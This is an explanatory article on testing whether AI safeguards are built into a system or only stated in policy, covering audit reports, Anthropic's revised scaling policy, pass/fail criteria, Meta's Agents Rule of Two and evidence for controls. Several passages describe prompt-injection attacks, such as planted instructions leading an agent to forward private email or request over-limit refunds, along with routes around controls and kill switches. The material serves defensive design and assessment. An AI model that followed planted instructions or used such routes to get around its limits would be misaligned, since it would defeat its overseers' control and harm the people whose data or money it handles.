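# Scorecards and pass/fail tests for whether AI safeguards are built into a system

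## What it means for a safeguard to be built into a system

A safeguard is a technical measure or process meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a limit on the files the system can open. Developers announce their safeguards in policies, product pages and technical reports. Scorecards and pass/fail tests help customers, insurers, regulators and a developer's own staff find out whether a safeguard exists in the system (its code, permissions, isolation and controls) or is only described in those documents.

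An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the commands the model writes, so it can run programs, edit files and open web pages. A company might want an agent to work on confidential records without using the internet. It can write "do not use the internet" in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts work, or it can run the agent on a machine with no network connection.

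The two versions usually behave alike, but they differ when the model writes a command to fetch a web page, perhaps by mistake or because an attacker planted an instruction in a document the agent had to read. If the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, the software runs the command and the page loads, whereas on a machine without a connection the command returns an error.

The line in the prompt is a stated policy, which is a written promise, rule or instruction, including one that the developer gives to the model. The missing connection is a structural safeguard, which means that part of the system enforces it whatever the model outputs. The instruction still helps, since a well-trained model will obey it most of the time. But the model's behaviour can change with a new version or a cleverly worded document, and nobody can determine that behaviour from the system's settings.

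### Stated, present, operating, effective

The question "Does the agent have a safeguard against internet use?" contains four questions. Has the developer stated the safeguard anywhere? Is it present in a particular system, in the configuration that people actually use? Has it been operating on every machine for the whole period that matters? Is it effective, meaning that it stops the harm it is meant to stop?

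The answer to any of these questions can be yes while the answer to the next is no. For example, a safeguard can be stated but absent. The company might say on its security page that the agent has no internet access, but an engineer who opens the configuration used to start the agent's machines finds the ordinary network connection still attached. Whoever wrote the page was describing what the company planned to do.

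The configuration might instead omit the connection on the day the engineer checks it. Two weeks later, a colleague could restore the connection so that the agent can download a software library, then forget to remove it for a month. The safeguard would have been present at the inspection but would not have operated continuously over the quarter.

Even if the agent's network connection stays off everywhere for the whole quarter, confidential records can still leave the company. The agent might save its work in a folder it shares with another program, which copies the folder to a cloud service every night. The safeguard would then have worked without a fault but failed to prevent the harm, because the network connection was only one of the ways records could leave.

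The four do not strictly build on one another. A safeguard must be present to operate, but it can be present without anyone having stated it. For example, a developer may isolate an agent thoroughly and never mention it. A presence test establishes whether a structural safeguard exists in a named system and configuration, and an assessor (the person or body giving the answer) can often complete one by inspecting the system. An effectiveness test establishes whether the safeguard stops the harm, for example by having someone try to defeat it. The engineer in the last case could have run a presence test correctly without finding the shared folder.

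### How auditors separate design from operation

Accountants who audit service providers draw a version of this distinction in their SOC reports, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced in about 2011. A company that hands its payroll or data storage to an outside provider wants some assurance about that provider's controls, the auditor's word for safeguards in a broad sense. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. It comes in two types.

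In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether, at a point in time, management has described its system fairly and the controls are suitably designed, according to Accounting Today's *An introduction to SOC 2*. A Type 2 report covers a period. Bourke (2016), in *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* in the AICPA's journal, says it contains the Type 1 opinions, an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout that period, and the auditor's tests and their results. He is describing SOC 1, the sister report on controls over financial reporting, but notes that SOC 2 offers the same two types.

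The fullest breakdown is in *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), which sets out three claims that management makes in a SOC 2 Type 2 report and on which the auditor gives an opinion:

- the description matches the system that the provider designed and implemented during the period;
- the design of the controls was suitable for meeting the provider's service commitments and system requirements;
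- the controls operated effectively throughout the period.

The word "implemented" in the first claim means that the safeguard is present in the system. The Australian standard-setter AUASB also uses the word in its definition of a Type 1 report, which covers controls "designed and implemented as at a specified date".

The auditors' phrase "operated effectively" is misleading when applied to AI, because auditors measure effectiveness against the provider's own service commitments and system requirements. If the provider promised a machine without a network connection, and the machine never had one, that control operated effectively. The nightly copying of the folder matters only if another commitment covers it. The three claims, as worded, also don't require anyone to attack the system.

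A limited scope can also make a clean report less meaningful. When a provider relies on another firm, management may choose what the comparison calls the carve-out method, which leaves that firm's controls out of the description. If a cloud company supplies an agent's isolation, the agent's provider could then get a clean SOC 2 report from an auditor who never tested that isolation. The opinion also depends on the auditor having done the work. On its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a vendor offering SOC services.

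### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

The difference between stating a safeguard and having one now matters in practice because AI developers have been rewriting their promises. In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under this version, if a model reached a set level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels.

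PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original position on what would happen if safeguards were not ready: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The 2024 version kept what the company's changelog describes as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

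Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally". Its main reason is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) added that some requirements at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to meet alone. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety and it cannot yet do the same.

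Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old policy, from its second version on, already let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer was passing one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. They also note that others think the original commitment was stronger than this suggests. On balance, they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

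For a tester, though, the more useful finding in Williams and Freund is that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen what users send and what the model writes back), access controls and security controls. The policy's revision on 24 February was its largest so far, but a tester able to inspect the classifiers that day would presumably have found them unchanged. Williams and Freund's analysis cannot confirm this because it covers a policy, which shows what the company has stated but not which classifiers are running.

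A company can withdraw a stated policy by editing a document. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose the edit, and the board approves it after consulting a separate oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company commits to publishing the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows three further versions by 26 May, all with much smaller changes. One of them stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

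Safeguards built into a system can also be removed, often with less formality. If an agent has been cut off from the network, an engineer with the right access can reconnect it by changing one line of a configuration file, without a board vote or a public changelog. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want automated monitoring for, among other things, configuration drift, which occurs when a system's settings gradually move away from the ones an auditor saw.

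A stated policy and a structural safeguard differ in degree, and much of the difference depends on who can undo them. Anyone whose text reaches the model has some chance of overriding a line in its prompt, while restoring a network connection that was cut off as a safeguard requires an account with permission to edit the configuration. If the agent itself has that permission, the safeguard is no longer structural, because the model can remove it by writing a command.

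Developers can also make safeguards harder for their own staff to remove. The security plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 call for more than one person to approve access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for the security team to review infrastructure changes. The plans describe these controls but are labelled non-binding, so an assessor would still have to check whether the controls exist. Scorecards for sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run agents, can rate safeguards by how strongly they are enforced.

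### Checklists, indexes and yes/no answers

A criterion is one question with a written rule for answering it. A checklist is a list of criteria that an assessor answers one at a time, and its result is the list of answers. An index combines a set of criteria into a score or grade so that people can compare systems or companies, as the Future of Life Institute does when it turns 37 indicators into letter grades. A binary criterion allows only a yes or no answer about the safeguard. If the evidence doesn't establish either answer, the assessor records "not shown", which describes the evidence and leaves open whether the safeguard exists.

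One binary criterion is whether the agent's machine has a network connection in the configuration that customers use. A second assessor who checks the same machine should get the same answer, today or next month, and a developer who disagrees can point to the setting that proves the assessor wrong. A score of three out of five for "isolation" can't be checked or disproved in this way, because another assessor might give a four based on exactly the same facts.

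Precise wording makes a test easier to correct, as happened with one of Anthropic's yes/no thresholds. Version 3.0 set the threshold for automated research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the overall pace at which AI capabilities advance or the productivity of researchers, and that a model could meet one definition without meeting the other. Five weeks later, Anthropic wrote in version 3.1 that it meant the overall pace of advance.

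A yes-or-no answer leaves out differences of degree. An agent that can reach one internal server and an agent that can reach the whole internet both have a network connection, though the second is far more exposed. Similarly, a classifier counts as present whether it stops nearly every dangerous request or half of them.

The loss matters most when the thing being tested is a matter of degree. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called the company's old pause rule a "binary trigger". Anthropic reported that its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. On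 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the rule, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Another argument for the rewrite, Williams and Freund report, is that the company had a financial reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause.

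Binary criteria suit presence tests better than effectiveness tests because it is much easier to settle whether, for example, a network connection exists than how well a safeguard works. An assessor can ask more yes/no questions to recover some of the information about degree that a single answer leaves out. If the agent has a connection, the assessor can ask whether it reaches only the addresses on a written list and whether the agent can edit that list.

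## How to write a pass/fail criterion for a safeguard

Two assessors will agree about an agent's network connection only if they look at the same configuration and accept the same evidence. A usable criterion settles such points in writing before the test starts. It has seven parts:

- the system and configuration under test, including the version;
- the harm that the safeguard should prevent;
- the action that it must block;
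- the enforcement point, which is the place in the system where something allows or blocks that action;
- the people and accounts that can switch it off;
- the evidence that the assessor must see;
- the answer when that evidence is missing.

For the agent that works on confidential records, a criterion with all seven parts might read:

> To keep client records from reaching outsiders, the host machine's firewall refuses any connection that a program run by the records agent (release 4.2, production configuration) tries to open to an address outside the company. Two named engineers can change the firewall's rules, but the agent's account cannot. The assessor must see the rules, exported that day from a running machine, and the log entry for a refused test connection. If either is missing, the answer is "not shown".

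The configuration comes first because a change to almost any component can change the result. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for turning evidence about an AI system into a decision on whether to deploy it. The method treats the model's prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, memory and controls as part of the system under test. Each piece of evidence carries a "configuration pin", a record of the versions in place when it was collected. When a component changes, only the evidence that depends on it needs review. The result of the firewall test above would still be valid with a new model, since the firewall treats every model's traffic alike, but not with new firewall rules.

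The harm and the action need separate entries because blocking the action doesn't always prevent the harm. In the earlier shared-folder case, records left the company even though the agent had no connection. An assessor who reads "keep client records from reaching outsiders" next to "open a connection" may notice this gap, even though the presence test covers only the connection.

Naming the enforcement point tells the assessor where to look. If a developer can't name one, the safeguard is probably a stated policy.

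The last part stops assessors from filling gaps in the evidence with their own guesses. Without it, one assessor will trust a developer who can't produce the firewall log and another will fail the system. Srivastava gives every claim one of four statuses: supported within stated bounds, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. "Unresolved" serves the same purpose as "not shown", and "not applicable" requires a written justification that others can review.

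### Three vague criteria, rewritten

A developer could claim that its system "has human oversight" because an employee reads a weekly report, because a manager can open a dashboard, or because nothing leaves the system until someone approves it. For a customer-support agent that can issue refunds, a testable version is:

> To prevent fraudulent payouts by the support agent (release 3.1, live configuration), the payment service refuses any refund above €200 unless an employee has approved that amount for that customer within the past hour. Only the payments team can change this check, and the agent's account cannot create approvals. The assessor must see the code for the check, the list of accounts that can approve refunds, and the log of a refused test refund. If any of this evidence is missing, the result is "not shown".

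The weekly report and the dashboard now fail, because neither can stop a payment. Srivastava also marks an oversight claim as refuted if the reviewer can't block or reverse the action. The one-hour limit is based on *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents through the operating system, which recommends that approvals expire and have a limited scope. Otherwise, a single approval in January could cover every refund that year.

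An employee who approves every request without reading it would still satisfy the rewritten criterion. An effectiveness test, which checks whether reviewers catch mistakes, needs its own criterion. For this test, Srivastava would plant errors among the requests at a realistic workload and measure how many the reviewers detect.

"Has a kill switch" leaves open what stops when someone uses the switch. A button in a chat window might end the conversation while a program that the agent started an hour ago keeps running. A better criterion is:

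> To limit the damage from an agent that misbehaves, an on-call operator can run a command that ends every process started by the support agent (release 3.1, live configuration) and revokes its credentials within 60 seconds. The host machine and the login service carry out the command without the model's cooperation. Only the operations team can change the command, and the agent's account cannot disable it or restart the agent. The assessor must see the access settings and the log of a drill from the past 90 days in which the agent had a background job running. If either is missing, the assessor records the result as "not shown".

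This excludes a switch that works by sending the model a message asking it to stop, and it gives the assessor something to time. But a successful drill shows only that the switch worked on that occasion. In a worked example with invented data, Srivastava calculates that ten successes in ten drills give a 95% confidence interval of 69% to 100% for the success rate, which is consistent with a switch that fails three times in ten.

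"Limits agent permissions" has the opposite defect, because almost any system passes. An agent with an administrator's account on one database still lacks access to the other databases, so its permissions have a limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. The criterion therefore has to list the actions:

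> To keep customers from seeing each other's data, the support agent's account (release 3.1, live configuration) can only read the policy documents, read the logged-in customer's account, and request a refund. The database refuses any query about another customer. Only the database team can widen these permissions. The assessor must see the permissions exported from the login service and the log of a refused query about a second customer. If either is missing, the assessor records the result as "not shown".

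The assessor can now compare two lists and fail the system if the exported one has any extra entries. The rewritten criterion also fails agents that share an employee's account, since that account will nearly always have permissions that aren't on the other list. If the agent can hand work to other agents, the criterion should cover them too. Srivastava requires that no agent receive authority from another agent that lacked that authority itself.

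### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, a component that stands between programs and the resources they use, such as files, and allows or refuses each attempt at access. The three requirements for a reference monitor give computer security a general test for enforcement points, and an assessor can turn them into yes/no questions.

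- Does every attempt go through it?
- Is it safe from tampering?
- Is it small enough for someone to verify?

The refund agent could fail the first question even if the payment service checks every refund request perfectly. If a developer also gave the agent a general tool for editing the company's database, including the table of pending payments, the agent could write a refund straight into that table. To answer yes, the assessor has to list every route from the agent to the money, which takes longer than looking at the check itself.

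Tampering includes changes to the data that the monitor relies on. If the €200 limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit, the safeguard fails, even if the code is well protected.

The question about size is the hardest to answer with yes or no, because "small enough" is a matter of degree. Anderson wanted people to be able to analyse and test the monitor completely. An assessor could therefore ask whether a named person outside the development team has read all the code that makes the decision and can show a test for each possible outcome. A few hundred lines that compare an amount with a limit can pass, but a language model that judges whether a refund looks suspicious can't, because nobody can read its weights and work out what it will decide. Such a model isn't a reference monitor, though it may still be a useful safeguard.

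*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* applies the idea to agents by treating everything the model writes as a proposal. Software with fixed rules checks each proposed action against the policy and the agent's permissions before the action runs. The design assumes that attackers will sometimes get the model to follow planted instructions, and it limits what those instructions can achieve.

### What no safeguard can enforce

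Some requirements fail as criteria for structural safeguards because no component could enforce them, however well they are worded. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. Basin et al. (2012) summarise the answer as two conditions. First, the sequence of the system's actions must be enough to determine whether the system has complied. Second, a compliant run must never contain a violation along the way, so later good behaviour can't make up for an earlier breach.

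"The agent must report every security incident" does not meet the second condition. An agent that hasn't reported an incident by Tuesday might still report it on Wednesday, so a monitor can never establish that the agent has broken the rule. Requiring a report within 24 hours lets the monitor detect a violation, but not prevent one, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin and his co-authors refined Schneider's account to separate actions that a mechanism can prevent from those that it can only observe. An enforceable version would be "the agent cannot start a new task while it has an unreported incident", because the system can prevent the agent from starting a task. This version depends on something else recording the incidents.

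*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents and states two limits: a safeguard can block only events the system controls, and it can base its decision only on what it observes.

Their example is an agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application, finds it complete and asks to mark it as ready. Suppose Oma changes the form just before that request and nothing records her edit. The safeguard can't prevent the edit, because it doesn't control Oma. It can't detect the edit either, because it receives the same information as it would if she had left the form alone.

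Alglave and Cousot prove that a safeguard must make the same decision in any two situations that look the same to it. In Oma's case, it must therefore approve both requests, one of them wrongly, or refuse both, one of them needlessly. A safeguard that never approves wrongly has to refuse whenever any situation it can't tell apart from the current one would be unacceptable. Further analysis of the old records won't help. The safeguard needs a new source of information, in this case a service that detects edits to the form.

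A small test used eight invented cases, three valid and five invalid. A check of the agent's permissions and interfaces let through four of the invalid cases, while the full set of checks, which included whether the evidence was still current, stopped all five. Eight cases without a live model can't show how often such failures occur, but they illustrate that an agent can have permission to act while relying on outdated evidence.

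Two requirements from *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) show the difference between what a safeguard can and can't enforce. One is that the system must block any tool call (a request from the model for software to do something) that would carry sensitive data to an unauthorised destination. For an agent that can send email, this could work as follows:

1. Software marks each client record as sensitive when the agent reads it.
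2. The model asks the mail service to send a message.
3. The mail service checks whether the message carries the mark and whether the recipient is on an approved list.
4. If it carries the mark and the recipient isn't on the list, the mail service refuses to send it.

The system controls whether the message is sent, and the mail service has both facts before it decides. But the model might summarise a client record in its own words, and no software can reliably trace which words came from the record. To be safe, the mail service has to treat everything the model writes after reading a client record as sensitive. It will then refuse some harmless messages, as Alglave and Cousot's result predicts. The criterion becomes "once the agent has read a client record in a session, the mail service refuses every message to an address that is not on the list", which an assessor can check.

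The other requirement is that an agent's decision must depend only on content that matters for the task. If an agent grades scientific papers, a sentence of self-promotion planted in a paper should not change the grade. A grade of 8 out of 10 isn't enough to tell whether the agent followed this rule, because that depends on the grade it would have given without the sentence. The safeguard could have the agent also grade a copy with the irrelevant sentences removed, but it would first need to know which sentences were irrelevant, which is the judgement that was in doubt.

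An assessor can still test this second requirement by submitting each paper twice, with and without a planted sentence, and counting how often the grade changes. The resulting rate measures effectiveness. For a pass/fail test of the system's structure, the developer needs a related requirement that software can enforce, such as "the system does not send the agent's grade to anyone until an editor has entered their own".

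### R-BED's rule on model output

Srivastava requires developers to list every action a system can cause, set a limit for each, and have every limit "enforced by a mechanism that does not depend on model output". This is close to the definition of a structural safeguard. His hypothetical refund agent shows why the wording matters.

The developer of that agent claims that a note planted in the documents the agent reads can't override the refund policy. Three of 20 planted notes lead the model to request a refund above the limit, which refutes the claim. The developer also claims that a check on the company's server rejects refunds above the limit whatever the model writes. Testers force 25 such requests and none goes through. But Srivastava set the maximum tolerable failure rate at 10% before the test, and zero failures in 25 attempts are consistent with a true rate as high as 13.7%, so he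 marks this claim as unresolved.

The developer then adds an independent authorisation service, and a reviewer from outside the team forces 60 attempts. The planted notes fool the model into requesting excessive refunds as easily as before, but none of the 60 goes through. This puts the upper bound at 6.0%, and the claim about the server now has support.

These calculations assume the server's check might fail at random. If the check simply compares an amount with a limit, an assessor would probably learn more from reading the code and tracing every route to the payment system than from another 60 attempts. Trials are more informative when the mechanism is too complicated to read.

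Taken literally, though, "does not depend on model output" would exclude the authorisation service, since the service has to read the amount the model requested. "Holds whatever the model outputs" expresses the intention better. Srivastava's scale for controls comes closer to this. A control reaches his "Designed" level only after a review confirms that it works outside the model's judgement, that the model controls no path around it, and that it fails safe. The last condition, which the reference monitor's three questions don't cover, means that no refund should go out if the authorisation service crashes.

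The rule is also hard to apply to limits on what a model may say. If a support agent must not give legal advice, for example, there is no amount to compare or permission to remove. A second model could screen the answers, but its accuracy would need testing, and assessors could reasonably disagree about whether this screening satisfies the rule.

Srivastava, an independent researcher, says that nobody has yet validated any part of R-BED empirically. He also warns that a record can satisfy all his rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests behind it were poor.

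### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a criterion for limiting the damage from prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Until researchers can reliably detect such attacks, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
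- C: it can change state (for example, edit a file or make a booking) or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to use "another reliable means of validation".

Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends a spam email with hidden instructions to collect the user's private messages and forward them. The attack works because Email-Bot has all three properties, so the developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. Email-Bot could read messages only from trusted senders, run in a test environment without private data, or send email only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

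The rule is useful as a pass/fail criterion because an assessor can apply it without attacking the system. It concerns what the agent can do, and much of that is visible in the agent's permissions and connections.

The evidence supports its premise that detection is unreliable. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's own detector, on 8,400 emails in which the two versions of each message differed only by a clause claiming authority for a request. The detector scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The test was hard because the detector saw only the email, not what the user had authorised. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere broke 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of them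 with a success rate above 90%. A developer therefore can't remove property A by installing a detector.

Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, called the rule the best practical advice available. His own earlier warning, the "lethal trifecta", covered only the theft of private data, while Meta's rule also covers agents that change things. He later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, because an agent that reads untrustworthy material and can change state may do harm even without access to private data. One of the people behind the rule replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can only change things that don't matter much. Meta still changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that the rule is a minimum.

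The undefined terms are a bigger problem for an assessor. Meta suggests close friends as an example of trustworthy senders, but a friend can forward a malicious email without noticing. It's also unclear whether an agent changes state when it saves a note to its own memory. If saving a note doesn't count, an attacker's instructions could enter the memory in one session and take effect in a later one, when the agent reads nothing untrustworthy from outside.

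The rule that inspired Meta's is more helpful here. Under that rule, programmers working on the Chromium browser should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (*Chromium Docs*, reproduced in Willison, 2025). Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* defines inputs as untrustworthy if they come from an untrustworthy source or have a complicated format. Two programmers could still disagree about whether a particular source is trustworthy, but they would at least be applying the same definition.

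The exception for human approval is the loosest part of the rule. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that some of the most popular uses, such as agents working in the background, won't fit the rule easily. Developers of those agents will want to rely on the exception, so an assessor should test the approval step against a criterion like the one for refunds above.

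### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers may build oversight measures into the system before selling it, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put into practice, or do both.

An assessor who examines only the product could therefore find no oversight mechanism in a system that complies with the law. For example, the provider of a tool that ranks job applicants might tell employers to have a recruiter review every rejection. The employer's own software then determines whether a rejection can go out unreviewed. The criterion has to specify which organisation's configuration the assessor is testing, and a pass at one employer is not evidence that another would pass.

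Most of Article 14 is too general for a yes/no answer. For example, it requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. But one requirement is nearly usable as a criterion already. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. An assessor can look for the point where the software blocks an unverified match. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, so the criterion would also need to cover whether one applies.

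Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys.

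### Naming a mechanism or a property

A yes/no rule can reject a design that is just as good as the one its author had in mind. The Rule of Two does this if an assessor applies it literally. Suppose an agent starts by searching the web, which gives it properties A and C. Later in the same session, it permanently loses the ability to communicate or change anything outside, and then gains access to internal records. It fails because it has had all three properties during the session, even though it never had access to the records and a way to send them out at the same time. Meta recognises that a one-way switch like this can be safe and allows it, but an assessor with only the one-sentence version of the rule would have to fail the agent.

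The risk is greatest when a criterion names a mechanism, which is a particular way of building the safeguard. A criterion can instead name a property that the system must have however it is built. The table compares the two kinds of criterion for the safeguards discussed above.

| Criterion that names a mechanism | Criterion that names a property | Good design that fails the mechanism version | Bad design that passes the mechanism version |
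|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine has no network card | No program the agent runs can reach an address outside the company | A machine with a network card behind a firewall that refuses outside addresses | A machine with no network card that passes commands to a second machine with internet access |
| The dashboard has an "approve" button for refunds | No refund above €200 goes out until an employee approves that amount for that customer | Employees approve large refunds in the bank's own system | The button works, but the payment goes out first |
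| The product has a stop button | An operator can end all the agent's processes and revoke its credentials within 60 seconds | Operators use a typed command | The button closes the chat while background jobs continue |

Criteria that name a mechanism are quicker to check and produce fewer disagreements. For example, anyone can see whether a machine has a network card. But developers can satisfy these criteria by installing the named part without making it do anything useful, and the criteria go out of date when engineers find better methods.

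Criteria that name a property are harder to satisfy with a token component and leave developers free to choose a design, but they are also harder to assess. For example, a single refused connection doesn't establish that "no program the agent runs can reach an outside address", because the criterion covers every program and every route. Two competent assessors may check different routes and reach different answers.

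The wording of Article 14 suggests a compromise. People overseeing a system should be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The test is whether they can halt the system safely, and a button is one accepted way to make that possible. A criterion for network isolation could likewise state the required property and list two or three mechanisms that an assessor may accept after a simple check, such as a missing network card on a machine with no link to any other. A developer with a different design could still pass by showing that the design has the property. The assessor would record the reasons for accepting it so that the next assessor can treat the same design the same way.

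## What counts as proof that a safeguard exists

A criterion has to specify the evidence that the assessor must see, and some kinds of evidence prove far more than others. Suppose a company says its purchasing agent can't spend more than €500 a day, because the payment service refuses any purchase that would take the day's total over that limit. An assessor could learn about the limit from a public statement, a survey answer, an internal document, the configuration or source code, a live probe, or logs covering a period. These are listed roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

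### From public statements to logs

A public statement, such as a line on a company's security page, proves only that the company has stated a policy. If the page says an AI agent has a spending limit, customers can complain when the agent overspends, but the limit may still be only planned, or may cover only some accounts. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed set of controls for generative AI, writes that "publishing a framework is not evidence that it has been implemented". Some indexes that compare AI companies nevertheless have little evidence besides public documents.

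A survey answer is slightly better evidence than a company's website because the assessor chooses the question. A company can leave an awkward subject off its website, but if an assessor asks which component refuses a purchase above the limit, the company has to name one or visibly avoid the question. An honest answer can still be wrong, especially if the person filling in the survey works in the legal department and has never seen the payment service. Vague questions make the answers even less reliable. For example, a company could truthfully answer yes to "Do you limit your agent's spending?" because its prompt tells the agent to be thrifty.

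Staff write internal documents, such as design specifications, for colleagues who have to build or run the system, so they have less reason to make it look better than it is. An assessor can learn from a specification where the enforcement point should be and who chose the figure of €500. However, a specification describes what someone intended to build, and it stays the same when the system changes. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, complain that most teams treat compliance as paperwork with no connection to the code, and that the evidence is six months old when an auditor asks for proof.

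The system's own configuration and source code show the spending limit, the check that applies it and the accounts that can change it. The code also shows how the system handles cases that testers might not think to try, such as a purchase in another currency.

The main danger is checking the wrong version of the system. Developers usually keep a test version, known as staging, alongside the production version that people use. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating a staging configuration as a substitute for the deployed system. A developer may also run previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Finding a safeguard in one version doesn't establish that the others have it.

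In a live probe, the assessor uses the agent's account to attempt a purchase that the limit should block. A refusal shows that something in the running system stopped the purchase, but not necessarily the limit. The payment service would also refuse a €600 order if the card had expired. The assessor should therefore make a small purchase first, to confirm that the card works, and then check that the limit is the stated reason for the refusal. Even then, the probe tests only one way of making a purchase, at one time.

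Logs can show that a €500 daily spending limit kept working. If the assessor has every purchase and refusal from the past quarter, they can add up each day's spending and look for a total above €500. Finding none means little if the agent never tried to spend more than €80 a day, because the log would look the same without a limit. Purchases made through another channel may not appear in the log.

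Someone could also edit the log. Eslamimehr's design makes edits detectable with digital signatures and hashes, which are short codes that software computes from a record and that change if the record does. This protection assumes that the company divides control of the signing keys among people with different roles, and it can't recover an event that nobody recorded.

The order from weakest to strongest has exceptions. For a rule as simple as a daily limit, the source code, together with proof that production runs it, may be more convincing than logs from a quarter in which nothing tested the limit. The last three kinds of evidence also complement one another. The code shows how the limit treats every amount, a probe shows that it works in the running system, and the logs show whether it stayed in force.

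### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes a guide to assessing safeguards in computer systems, known as SP 800-53A. Assessors use it to verify that an organisation has implemented its controls, and that the controls meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired results. The guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, describes three methods:

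- **Examine:** review, inspect, observe, study or analyse specifications, mechanisms or activities.
- **Interview:** hold discussions with people in the organisation.
- **Test:** exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare what happens with what should happen.

A survey answer is in effect a written interview and a live probe is a test, while the other kinds of evidence come from examining something. An assessor will often need to go back and forth between the methods. For the spending limit, the work might go like this:

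1. **Examine the payment service.** The assessor exports its settings from production and finds a daily limit of €500 on the agent's account. The code adds each new purchase to the day's total and refuses it if the sum is above the limit. Only two people in the finance team can change the figure.
2. **Interview the staff.** The assessor separately asks an engineer and a finance officer how the agent pays for things. The engineer describes the payment service. The finance officer mentions that one stationery supplier sends a monthly invoice.
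3. **Examine the agent's other accounts.** The agent has a login for that supplier's website. Orders there go on the company's account without passing through the payment service.
4. **Test the payment service.** On a day with no earlier spending, the assessor uses the agent's account to buy something for €20, and the purchase goes through. The service then refuses an order for €490, giving the limit as the reason, but accepts one for €480, which brings the total to exactly €500. The next day, the assessor submits two €300 orders at the same instant, in case the service checks both before adding either to the total. It accepts only one.
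5. **Test the supplier's website.** The assessor orders €510 worth of paper, and the order goes through.

Without the interview, the assessor would have passed the system. The finance officer's remark wasn't proof, but it helped the assessor work out where to look. The limit counts as present if the criterion is worded to cover only purchases through the payment service, but as absent if it covers everything the agent can spend.

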